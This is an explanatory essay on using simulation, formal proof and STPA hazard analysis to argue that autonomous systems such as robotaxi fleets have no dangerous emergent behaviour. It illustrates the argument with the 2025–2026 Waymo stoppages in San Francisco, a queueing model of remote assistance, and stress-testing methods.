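# Simulation and proof as evidence that an autonomous system has no dangerous emergent behaviour

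## What emergent behaviour is, and what showing its absence would require

An autonomous system is a machine, or a group of machines, that chooses its own actions for long stretches without a person steering it, such as a driverless taxi, a warehouse full of robots, or a drone that keeps clear of other aircraft. Such systems consist of many parts, often from different suppliers, and the whole can do harm even when every part does what its supplier promised. Before such a system is used around people, someone has to claim that this will not happen, and someone else has to decide whether to believe it. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, in which engineers run the system in a virtual world and look for harmful behaviour, and from mathematical proof, in which they deduce from a description of the system that such behaviour cannot occur.

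### Basic terms

A component is a part with defined inputs and outputs, such as a sensor, a program, a whole vehicle, or a control-room operator who responds when a vehicle requests help. The composed system is the components together with their interactions and the environment they share. Each run of the composed system produces a trace, the sequence of states that the system and its environment pass through. A specification is the written set of properties that engineers check a component or system against, by testing or proof. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the composed system that the analysis of its components did not predict. Plenty of it is harmless or even useful, so a safety claim has to exclude only the harmful kind.

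A traffic jam without an obstacle is an everyday example. Physicists in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with no junctions or narrowing, and asked the drivers to hold a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew as the braking added up from car to car, until some cars stood still. The cluster of stopped cars travelled backwards round the track, although every driver was trying to go forwards. Here the components are the cars with their drivers, and a trace is the record of all 22 positions and speeds over time. An inspector who watched one car alone on the track would have found nothing wrong, because a jam needs more than one car.

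A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences; a program has the property if every sequence it can produce lies in the set. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P goes wrong at some definite point. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and β for any continuation:

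σ ∉ P ⟹ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

A safety property is one that, if violated, is violated within a finite number of states, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. "No two vehicles ever occupy the same space" is a safety property, so a finite recording of a collision is enough to refute it.

Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. No finite recording can refute it, because the car may still move however long it has stood still. To test such a requirement, an engineer has to add a deadline, which turns it into a safety property such as "the car moves off within two minutes". A few requirements concern all the traces together rather than any single trace. *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity* (2014), a conference poster,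 gives the example of a service's average response time. A limit on crashes per million kilometres is the same kind of requirement, so one crash does not show that it has been violated.

### Emergent relative to what

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has given the account of emergence that is easiest to apply in engineering. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby (2013) says he suspects that the word is "more glitter than substance", but he begins with the distinction philosophers draw between strong and weak emergence. In strong emergence, the behaviour of the whole affects the parts, as when a flock of birds flows around an obstruction and each bird responds to its neighbours. It is then not obvious that anyone could compute the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. In weak emergence one can compute it, but only by simulation, because no accurate description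 of the system is simpler than the system itself. The notion of weak emergence goes back to the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997).

Rushby thinks that weak emergence is relative to our models and so reflects our ignorance. Traffic jams look emergent to someone whose model contains only cars and their preferred speeds. If the model also includes the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake, it predicts ordinary jams. More sophisticated models also predict phantom jams. Once we can explain a quality of the whole in this way, it stops being emergent and becomes what Rushby calls resultant, a straightforward consequence of the parts.

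Philosophers dispute whether weak emergence is a fact about a system or only about what we know of it. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds to Bedau's definition the condition that the system's large-scale states be compressible, and argues that weak emergence so defined is a fact about the system. States are compressible, roughly, if a description much shorter than a full listing can reproduce them. If Berenstain is right, some behaviour will stay emergent however good our theories get.

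The dispute has limited bearing on safety, because an engineer only has to show that no possible trace contains the bad event, not predict which trace will occur. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on an invariance argument. One finds a condition that holds at the start, then shows that every step preserves it and that the bad event cannot occur while it holds. This can work even when nobody can predict the system's detailed behaviour without running it. For example, if every car on the ring always keeps enough distance to stop, the cars do not collide, wherever the jam forms.

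If "emergent" is relative, as Rushby has it, and means "not predicted by our analysis", then no one can check a trace for emergent behaviour, because a trace records positions and speeds but not what the analysts predicted. Whoever writes the safety claim therefore has to replace "this system has no dangerous emergent behaviour" with a statement about named harms, of the form "no trace of the composed system contains X", where X is described at the level of the whole system.

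Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a definition along these lines. Let F be a specification that comes out true or false, πᵢ the behaviour of agent i, and π the joint behaviour of all N agents. The system has an emergent property when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

that is, when the verdict on the whole differs from the verdicts on the parts taken together. Their demonstration is a small grid world with two rooms and one door. Each of two agents has to reach a target in the other's room; it loses a point for every step and gains fifty at the target. Each agent works out its route without regard to the other, and each route is the shortest one. But the agents start equally far from the door, so they arrive together, and neither ever gets through. It made no difference whether the agents planned their routes or learned them. Altmann and colleagues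 trace the fault to the step at which a designer splits one intended specification for the whole into a specification for each agent. Two agents in a toy world say nothing about how often this happens in real fleets, but they do show that it takes neither a broken part nor a complicated one.

### How a system of verified parts still fails

Suppose engineers verify every component of a system, combine the components in a design that should have properties P, Q and R, and verify those properties too, but the system still fails in operation. Rushby identifies two ways this can happen.

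One is an unanticipated requirement, a further property S that the system needed but nobody wrote down. Trying to verify S would have exposed the failure. Rushby suggests that people may miss such properties because they are expressed in terms that apply to the whole system and not to its components. He takes an example from Black and Koopman: "collision" may well appear in the top-level safety goal of a driverless car, but the word has no meaning at the level of the components that brake, steer and accelerate.

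The other is an unanticipated interaction. The engineers showed that A together with B delivers P, and that A together with C delivers Q. Nobody considered what C might do to the dealings between A and B. With ‖ for "running together with" and ⊢ for "provably delivers":

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P

All three components may be behaving correctly by the properties that anyone checked. As an invented case, let A be a driverless taxi, B a remote operator and C the rest of the fleet. Taxi and operator together deliver P, an answer within ten seconds whenever the taxi is stuck. Taxi and fleet together deliver Q, that no two taxis collide. Then something confuses the entire fleet at once, every taxi calls the same operator, and P fails for nearly all of them. (Robotaxis in San Francisco have since supplied a real stoppage to set beside the invented one.)

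*Composing Safe Systems?* (Rushby, 2011) further divides unforeseen interactions into unexpected behaviour along known pathways and interactions along unknown ones. Engineers can close many of the unknown pathways inside a computer, for instance by preventing one program from writing into another's memory. They have less control over pathways through the physical machine. Rushby's example is Concorde, where debris from a burst tyre hit a fuel tank, although no wiring diagram would have shown a connection between the two.

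Rushby also explains why reasoning from parts to whole has a better reputation in this field than it deserves. It works most of the time, which is good enough for a laptop or a music player, but safety properties have to hold all the time, and the method is less reliable for those. For this reason, he says, the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. He writes that widespread emergent misbehaviour "seems inevitable", though by 2013 he had added that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years and the accident rate does not. Aviation evidently keeps much of this misbehaviour under control, but the two growth rates don't show which of its practices are responsible, or whether a younger industry with faster releases would get the same result.

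### Exhibiting a failure and excluding one

One run that contains a collision is enough to show that a system can collide. Showing that it never collides is harder, because that claim covers every run the system could ever produce, and a run without a collision rules out only itself as a counterexample. Many such runs may still justify a weaker, statistical claim about how probable a failure is, given assumptions about how engineers chose them. A collision in a simulator shows only that the simulated system can fail, and the real system might not fail in the same way.

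The best-known statement of the asymmetry is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which says that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Dijkstra argued from the example of a machine at his university that could multiply two 27-bit integers, which makes 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for.

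As a matter of logic, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, and that Dijkstra knew this. The obstacle is the number of cases, which grows quickly. Ten components with four modes each, such as normal, degraded, restarting and off, have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint modes. At one minute of simulation for each, one computer needs about two years and a thousand computers need less than a day, so exhaustive testing is practical. If every component also moves to its next mode once during the run, and the order of these changes matters, the ten changes can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. That makes about 3.8 × 10¹² runs, which would take the thousand computers about seven thousand years. This count still leaves out the exact timing of the changes,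 as well as the positions and speeds of everything else on the road, which vary continuously and cannot all be listed.

People sometimes apply a second calculation of Dijkstra's to composed systems. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of about pᴺ, so a hundred components at 99% have a 37% chance of all being correct. Even this is optimistic for emergent failures, because it counts only faults inside components. The two agents at the door would have failed even with p equal to 1.

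### What a proof covers

Dijkstra concluded that we have no hope of a convincing demonstration as long as we treat a mechanism as a black box, and that we must use our knowledge of its structure. Proof uses that knowledge. An invariance argument covers all the traces at once, however many there are. The result is a statement of the form "every trace of model M that meets assumptions A has property P". The real system can still be dangerous if it differs from M, if it runs in conditions that violate A, or if P does not rule out every dangerous behaviour.

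The model may leave out the behaviour that does the damage. Rushby gives a neat example in the self-checking pair, a common safeguard against hardware faults. Two identical processors compute the same function f of an input x, and a checker compares the results and raises a flag if they differ. Everyone knows that this fails if both processors break and produce the same wrong answer. Rushby examined the design with a model checker, a program that searches the possible executions of a model for a violation, and he left f entirely unspecified. The search turned up a case in which neither processor is faulty. The part that copies the input to the two processors garbles it, so that one receives y and the other z, and it happens that f(y) = f(z), which differs from f(x). The processors agree, no flag goes up, and the answer is wrong. Analysts commonly simplify such a model by putting something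 concrete in place of f, such as x + 1. But with x + 1 different inputs always give different outputs, the checker catches every mismatch, and this fault can no longer occur in the model. A proof about the simplified model could be free of error and still miss it. (The repair is easy once one knows: each processor also passes its input to the checker.)

Assumptions can fail unnoticed in the same way. Dijkstra proved a small division program correct by assuming perfect arithmetic. He answered the objection that no computer has it by saying that the prover must state exactly which properties of the machine the proof uses. To divide a number a, his program needed only exact whole-number arithmetic between 0 and 2a, and anyone can check whether a given machine provides that. He also admitted a mistake in implementing the programming language ALGOL 60. He and his colleagues let "x = y" come out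 true when the two numbers differed only in the last digit, so a programmer could no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c. They soon reversed the decision. A proof about a vehicle relies on assumptions about road grip, message delays and other drivers' behaviour, which, unlike computers, are not manufactured to a standard. When a component's surroundings are other components, engineers can at least ask the others to guarantee what it assumes. This pairing of assumptions and guarantees is called a contract.

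The list of properties is the hardest of the three to repair, because neither more computing nor a more careful proof adds a requirement that nobody wrote down. Simulation has a modest advantage here, because a person watching a replay can notice something that is on no list, while an automated search flags only the violations it was programmed to detect. Anyone standing beside the track in Japan, for example, could have seen the jam form without having a word for it beforehand.

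## Stating what must not happen

A safety claim needs a list of named harms, each precise enough that a program could search a trace for it, because nobody can check a trace for "dangerous emergent behaviour" as such. For example, a program could check that "no more than five taxis at a time stand in a traffic lane for over two minutes while waiting for a remote operator", but "the taxis cope with power cuts" is too vague. The limit of five applies to the taxis as a group, so nobody can check it by inspecting one taxi.

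Each entry also needs the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. Engineers call these the operational design domain: the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to work. If D is the domain and X the harm, the claim becomes

for every trace σ of the composed system: if σ stays within D, then X does not occur in σ

Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, since no taxi is safe in every depth of water. But it is also an easy way to make a claim true, because a harmful trace placed outside D no longer counts against the claim, even though it can still happen on the road. Conditions can also leave the domain while the system is running. In May 2026 a storm in Atlanta stranded several driverless taxis operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo said that the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash-flood advisory, according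 to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The list therefore needs entries for what the taxis must do when conditions leave the domain.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to compile such a list than brainstorming. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT set out the procedure in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). It treats safety as a control problem, so analysts ask how a controller meant to keep the system out of a harmful state could act wrongly, too late or not at all.

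Analysts begin with losses, which are anything the stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a death, a damaged vehicle, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. From the losses they derive hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. In the handbook's example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. Hazards must not mention components, so "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard, but "brake failure" is a cause. They must also avoid the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint on the whole system, for instance that an aircraft on the ground must keep a safe distance from other objects, and these constraints are the first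 entries on the list.

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a program, a person or an organisation. It sends control actions down to the process it controls and receives feedback from it. It uses a control algorithm to select actions and a process model to represent the state of the process internally. Problems often start when the process model no longer matches reality, as when a braking computer registers an aircraft as airborne after it has landed. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that never receives the feedback it would need to select safe actions.

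In the third step the analysts go through every control action and ask in what context it could be unsafe. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to an invented example, the permission that a remote operator gives a driverless taxi to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | The taxi blocks a lane although the junction is clear |
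| The operator gives it | The taxi enters the junction as a fire engine approaches |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The taxi blocks the lane for ten minutes before the answer arrives |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The permission still applies after a police officer has begun directing traffic |

The context matters because no engineer would build in an action that is always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also forbid analysts from excluding an unsafe action just because a backup exists, since the backup may fail.

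The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe action, or why a correct action would have no effect. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft lands with its automatic brakes armed, but they do not engage. The wheels slide over the water on the runway and turn too slowly, so the computer never receives the touchdown signal. Leveson and Thomas insist on full scenarios like this one because a bare list of causes ("sensor failure", "loss of power") hides how several factors combine. The simulation team can also run each scenario, and whoever attempts a proof can try to show that the system satisfies each constraint.

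### What an analysis of failures leaves out

The older methods look for failures. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and trace it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) note that engineers who apply ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, use both methods to find component failures. They propose adding STPA for fully automated vehicles because it also covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed.

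Leveson and Thomas trace the gap to assumptions that analysts make when they study a system part by part. Analysts assume that the parts behave the same alone as together, that feedback loops don't matter, and that examining interactions two at a time is enough. These assumptions were close enough to the truth for old electromechanical equipment, but they no longer are once software connects everything.

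One example is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers locked, as it must when an aircraft is in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and raised engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit an embankment. Listing the parts that could break would not have identified this accident, because no part had broken.

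Another example is closer to a fleet of taxis. A rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so each device worked as designed and disabled its car. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

It is harder to say how much better STPA performs overall. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and a result that one-sided needs independent confirmation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented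 at least four major incidents. That is encouraging for so little labour, but important defects are easier to identify after an incident has happened.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The Cyprus Mail reported that Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo gave its account publicly in a post titled *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the fire, and again in a filing of 30 January 2026 that answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state bodies that issue permits to robotaxi companies (Waymo, 2026).

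The taxis' rule was to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. In some cases, however, a taxi first sent a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited where it was until the answer came. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

They also worked for the first five hours of this one. Waymo detected dark signals from about noon and saw no notable problems. At around 3 pm it began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 pm requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some taxis waited for them at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or return them to the depot. The filing does not explain the timing of the surge. The rule would have passed a test under that afternoon's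 conditions.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. The company counted more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that day. It also logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer from which, by the Commission's definition, a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the taxi drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo cautions that the figure includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that without an expert review of each stop nobody can be sure the help was necessary. The filing does not include a separate count of taxis stuck at dark signals. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move a taxi themselves.

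Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the taxis there more context and reduces the number of requests.

Both changes fit STPA's categories. The people who could suspend the service acted nearly an hour after the surge began, and the alert gives them feedback they had lacked. The regional marking corrects the taxis' process model, which had represented each dark signal as a local anomaly. A competent analyst might still have missed the problem beforehand. The third row of the table makes the analyst ask what happens when permission comes late, but if the diagram shows one taxi and one operator, the likely answer is that a taxi blocks a lane for a while, which sounds tolerable. The analyst would see the problem only if the diagram showed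 hundreds of taxis sharing a few operators.

### How a queue appears

The same rule can be harmless in a small fleet and paralyse a large one. The following numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. If 800 taxis each meet a dark signal every five minutes and ask for confirmation half the time, they make 80 requests a minute. Twenty agents who need 30 seconds for each request can clear 40 a minute, so at first the backlog grows by 40 a minute.

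It does not grow without limit, because a taxi that is waiting does not meet any more signals. With W taxis waiting, the remaining 800 − W send (800 − W)/10 requests a minute, and so

dW/dt = (800 − W)/10 − 40 = 40 − W/10

If the queue starts empty, the solution is roughly W(t) = 400(1 − e^(−t/10)), with t in minutes. About 250 taxis are waiting after ten minutes, and the number levels off at 400, half the fleet. Each request then takes ten minutes on average, although an agent spends only 30 seconds on it.

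With 100 taxis and the same twenty agents, there would be 10 requests a minute, and the agents would be idle three quarters of the time. They would reach capacity at 400 taxis. Nothing about the taxi, the agent or the rule changes between 100 and 800 taxis, so no test of a single taxi with a single agent could reveal the difference. Reducing the number of requests would also help. If the 800 taxis sent requests at fewer than a quarter of dark signals instead of half, the twenty agents could keep up on average.

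The staffing in this example is realistic, but the demand is too high. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, which is about 43 vehicles per agent, compared with 40 in the example. Even allowing for the taxis that are waiting, the example's fleet would meet about 5,600 dark signals in the first hour, whereas Waymo reported a little over 7,000 crossings for the whole day. Waymo's agents also serve all its cities, so an outage in one city would not necessarily overload the whole pool. I expect the real queue was much shorter than the one in the example.

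### The missing fleet-level property

Every taxi that stopped in December was obeying a sensible requirement, which was not to enter a dark junction without being sure that it was safe. What was missing is a requirement on the fleet. Let wᵢ(t) be the time for which taxi i, at moment t, has been standing in a traffic lane or junction while waiting for a remote answer (zero if it is not waiting). Then one candidate is

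at every time t, the number of taxis i with wᵢ(t) > 120 seconds is at most K

This is a safety property, because a recording of K + 1 taxis over the limit at the same moment refutes it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" would be too weak, since a fleet could satisfy it while blocking half the city for an evening. An average would also be too weak, since a fleet that sends two million requests a year can have 99.9% of them answered on time and still get 2,000 late answers, all on the same night.

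The formula makes no distinction between fifty taxis in fifty side streets and fifty taxis outside a fire station, so a better version would set limits for particular roads. The domain has to include a power cut across a whole district, since "the taxi can handle a dark signal" doesn't cover hundreds of taxis meeting dark signals at the same time. Somebody also has to choose K, and a taxi company and a fire department would probably choose different values.

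Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, reached a similar conclusion from the pictures. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the operators may have to free particular vehicles first. That is difficult if the system "treats each AV as independent rather than as part of a broader system". An agent who answers the second taxi in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves. Smith also speculated that companies manage their queues of requests badly once demand exceeds capacity, which could make delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would. Waymo's accounts mention the volume of requests but not how the company sorted them.

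Another advantage of the property is that its limit on waiting taxis applies whatever made them stop, not just in a power cut. Waymo's new alert, by contrast, responds to requests about dark signals.

### The stoppages of 2026

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show in San Francisco caused severe congestion, and dozens of Waymo taxis were stranded. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people reported losing phone service. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the station that a taxi without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants cannot free a hundred cars at once. After the December outage, Koopman had already argued that robotaxi companies should face more requirements as their fleets grow.

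This was at least partly the same kind of failure as in December. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a line of taxis waited behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. This interaction within the fleet might not have broken the limit on taxis waiting for a remote answer, because the taxis in the line may not have been waiting for one. A broader property would count every taxi that is stationary when a human driver would have moved on. Waymo blamed the traffic, and it is not known whether the remote agents also had a backlog that night.

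The failures in the November 2026 floods, by contrast, were mostly failures of single vehicles. On 18 November heavy rain immobilised at least five Waymo taxis in San Francisco, by the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). CBS News's *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes single vehicles blocking separate flooded junctions. A taxi that drives into deep water would get stuck even if it were the only one in the city, so an analysis of one vehicle could have found the problem. Consistent with this, Waymo suspended the service before the next storms to keep its taxis out of conditions they could not handle, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

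### Why no list is complete

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is plausible but narrow. It means that any unsafe use of a given control action will fall into one of the four categories. Analysts can still miss a context in which the action is unsafe, leave a control action out of their diagram, or fail to consult someone who stood to lose something. If nobody had consulted the fire department, the analysts might never have listed "a fire engine cannot get through" as a loss, and everything that follows from it would be missing too.

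The method offers some protection against omissions. Every unsafe control action must be linked to a hazard, so one that can't be linked suggests that a hazard is missing, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to revise the list. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. These checks compare parts of the analysis with one another, so they can't detect a requirement that is missing from all of them, which is the same problem as Rushby's unanticipated requirement.

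Using STPA therefore does not guarantee that a company will find every hazard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes STPA as important for finding hazards that arise from non-obvious interactions between components, yet Waymo had the December stoppage five years later. The stoppage does not show that STPA failed, because Waymo does not mention in either of its accounts whether anyone had applied STPA to the taxis and remote agents together.

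The diagram itself also has a limitation. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually capture physical relationships, such as how close two components are. A diagram of Waymo's fleet drawn in the usual way would have arrows connecting each taxi to the remote agents and the fleet managers, but none connecting a taxi to the one stuck behind it.

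## Searching for failures in simulation

Once engineers have listed the things that must not happen, they can search for them by simulating the assembled system. Each component then receives inputs from the other components, whereas in a component test the tester chooses the inputs and has to guess what the rest of the system will do. A program checks every trace from the simulation against the list.

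*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that testing against a scripted car can miss. When one car runs the driving software and the other follows a script without reacting, the first car avoids a collision. When both cars run the software, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide because each keeps adjusting its path to the other.

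Component tests can still detect such failures once testers know which inputs to try. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted tests of the planning module, which determines how the car will move, from tests of the whole system. The module tests detected the same 658 collision failures and cut the time needed to reproduce them by 44% to 78%. In principle, a tester could have fed the planning module those inputs from the start, but nobody knew which ones to use until the whole system had run.

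### Random sampling

The simplest way to choose simulated situations is to draw them at random. Engineers specify a scenario distribution, which assigns probabilities to features such as the number of cars, their starting positions and speeds, and the density of the fog. A program repeatedly draws a scenario, runs it and checks the trace.

Random sampling is slow when a failure needs several unusual things at once. If a failure needs three independent conditions, each present in 1% of scenarios, one scenario in a million contains all three. At a minute per run, one computer needs almost two years on average to reach the first. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) also criticise random sampling because it does not target edge cases, by which they mean rare situations at the boundary of the operational design domain.

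The distribution can also make an important scenario practically impossible. Suppose a district has 100 traffic lights and each is dark 1% of the time. If the program draws the state of each light independently, the probability that all 100 are dark together is 10⁻²⁰⁰, so sampling will never produce a blackout in practice. In San Francisco, a fire in one substation caused a blackout. Engineers have to think of such common causes and add them to the distribution by hand.

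One advantage of random sampling is that the share of runs that fail estimates the probability of failure under the distribution. A search that deliberately seeks out bad scenarios does not directly give this estimate.

### Falsification with a robustness score

Falsification is an automated search for a trace that violates a specification. It usually relies on a robustness score, a number that measures how far a trace is from a violation. The score is positive if the trace satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. For the property "the distance between two vehicles is always above d", with D(t) for the distance at time t, the score of a trace σ is

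ρ(σ) = min over t of (D(t) − d)

Only the closest approach matters. Here is a short trace with d = 2 metres:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(t) (m) | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| D(t) − d (m) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

The score is 0.5, so the vehicles kept their distance with half a metre to spare. Suppose that the second vehicle starts a little earlier in the next run and the score falls to 0.2. Both runs would pass a simple pass-or-fail check, but the drop in score shows that the earlier start reduced the margin. The search program therefore tries an even earlier start, which may score −0.3, a violation.

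Many of these programs are genetic algorithms. They start with a set of random scenarios, simulate them, keep the ones with the worst scores, and make new scenarios by recombining those and changing some values at random. They repeat this until time runs out.

Choosing a score takes some care, and the fleet property from the previous section shows why. It allows at most K taxis at a time to wait longer than 120 seconds for a remote answer. An obvious score is K minus the number of taxis over the limit. But while every taxi waits less than 120 seconds, this score stays at K, whether the typical wait is 5 seconds or 115, and so the search gets no sign that a queue is building up. A better score uses the fact that the property holds exactly when the (K+1)th longest wait is at most 120 seconds:

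ρ(σ) = min over t of (120 − the (K+1)th longest wait at time t)

If K is 2 and the longest waits at the worst moment are 150, 140, 90 and 30 seconds, the score is 120 − 90 = 30. The score now falls steadily as the queue grows, long before the rule is broken.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier may find a collision that requires an improbable gust of wind at a precise moment, but engineers usually prefer to find the most likely failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing for this purpose in 2015 and applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system.

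The method treats the test as a sequential decision problem, in which a program makes one choice per time step and each choice affects what can happen later. The state sₜ is the state of the whole simulation at time t. The action xₜ is a disturbance, such as a gust, an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of pace. The simulator works out the next state from the current state and the disturbance. Engineers also supply p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability of each disturbance in each state. A common form of the total reward for a run is

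Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − penalty

where the penalty is zero if the run ends in a failure and α + βm otherwise. Here m is the closest the run came to a failure, for instance the smallest distance between two aircraft, and α and β are positive constants. The term βm works like a robustness score and draws the search towards near misses, while a large α makes almost any failure better than none. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the one with the highest reward is the most probable.

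Suppose a drone hits a wall if the gusts over four seconds add up to 4, where each second's gust x follows a standard normal distribution. Then log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant. One gust of 4 followed by three calm seconds contributes −8 to the reward, and four gusts of 1 contribute −2. The four small gusts are therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the single large one. A score based on distance alone would not distinguish between them, because the drone reaches the wall either way.

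Over many runs, the program learns which disturbances tend to cause failures, using reinforcement learning or a search over the tree of possible choices. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most likely failure. The ranking of failures also depends on the probabilities the engineers supplied. If they model sensor errors as independent from one second to the next, but a muddy lens spoils every reading for an hour, the method will rate an ordinary failure as nearly impossible.

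### Interactions inside one vehicle

A car's driving functions, or features, can interfere with one another because several of them control the same brake. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) studied two versions of a partial self-driving system from the company IEE. The system had four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. When these features issued conflicting commands, an integration component decided which one reached the brake, throttle or steering. The two versions used different rules for this decision.

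A feature interaction failure occurs when the complete system violates a safety requirement in some scenario, but the feature responsible for that requirement satisfies it when run alone in the same scenario. For example, pedestrian protection alone would have stopped the car, but the integration component passed on a weaker braking command.

Their search varied the positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the density of the fog. For each combination of a safety requirement and a branch (one outcome of a decision) in the integration component, the search tried to minimise a score that fell in stages from 3 to 0. A score above 2 meant that the run had not reached the branch. A score between 1 and 2 meant that the run had reached it, but the component had not yet replaced the responsible feature's command with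 a less safe one. A score between 0 and 1 meant that the component had done so without violating the requirement, and 0 meant a violation. Since metres and kilometres per hour are not comparable, they converted each distance x to x/(x + 1). In the last stage, a pedestrian 3 metres away gives a score of 0.75 and a pedestrian 1 metre away gives 0.5.

They compared this score with two simpler ones, running each search 20 times on each version for 12 hours. The table gives the average number of feature interaction failures per search.

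| What the score rewarded | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching every branch of the integration component | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Reaching branches and violating requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, and replacing a command with a less safe one | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search reached 100% branch coverage, which engineers often report as a measure of how thorough a test was. The worst search still found less than one failure on average in a system that had at least several.

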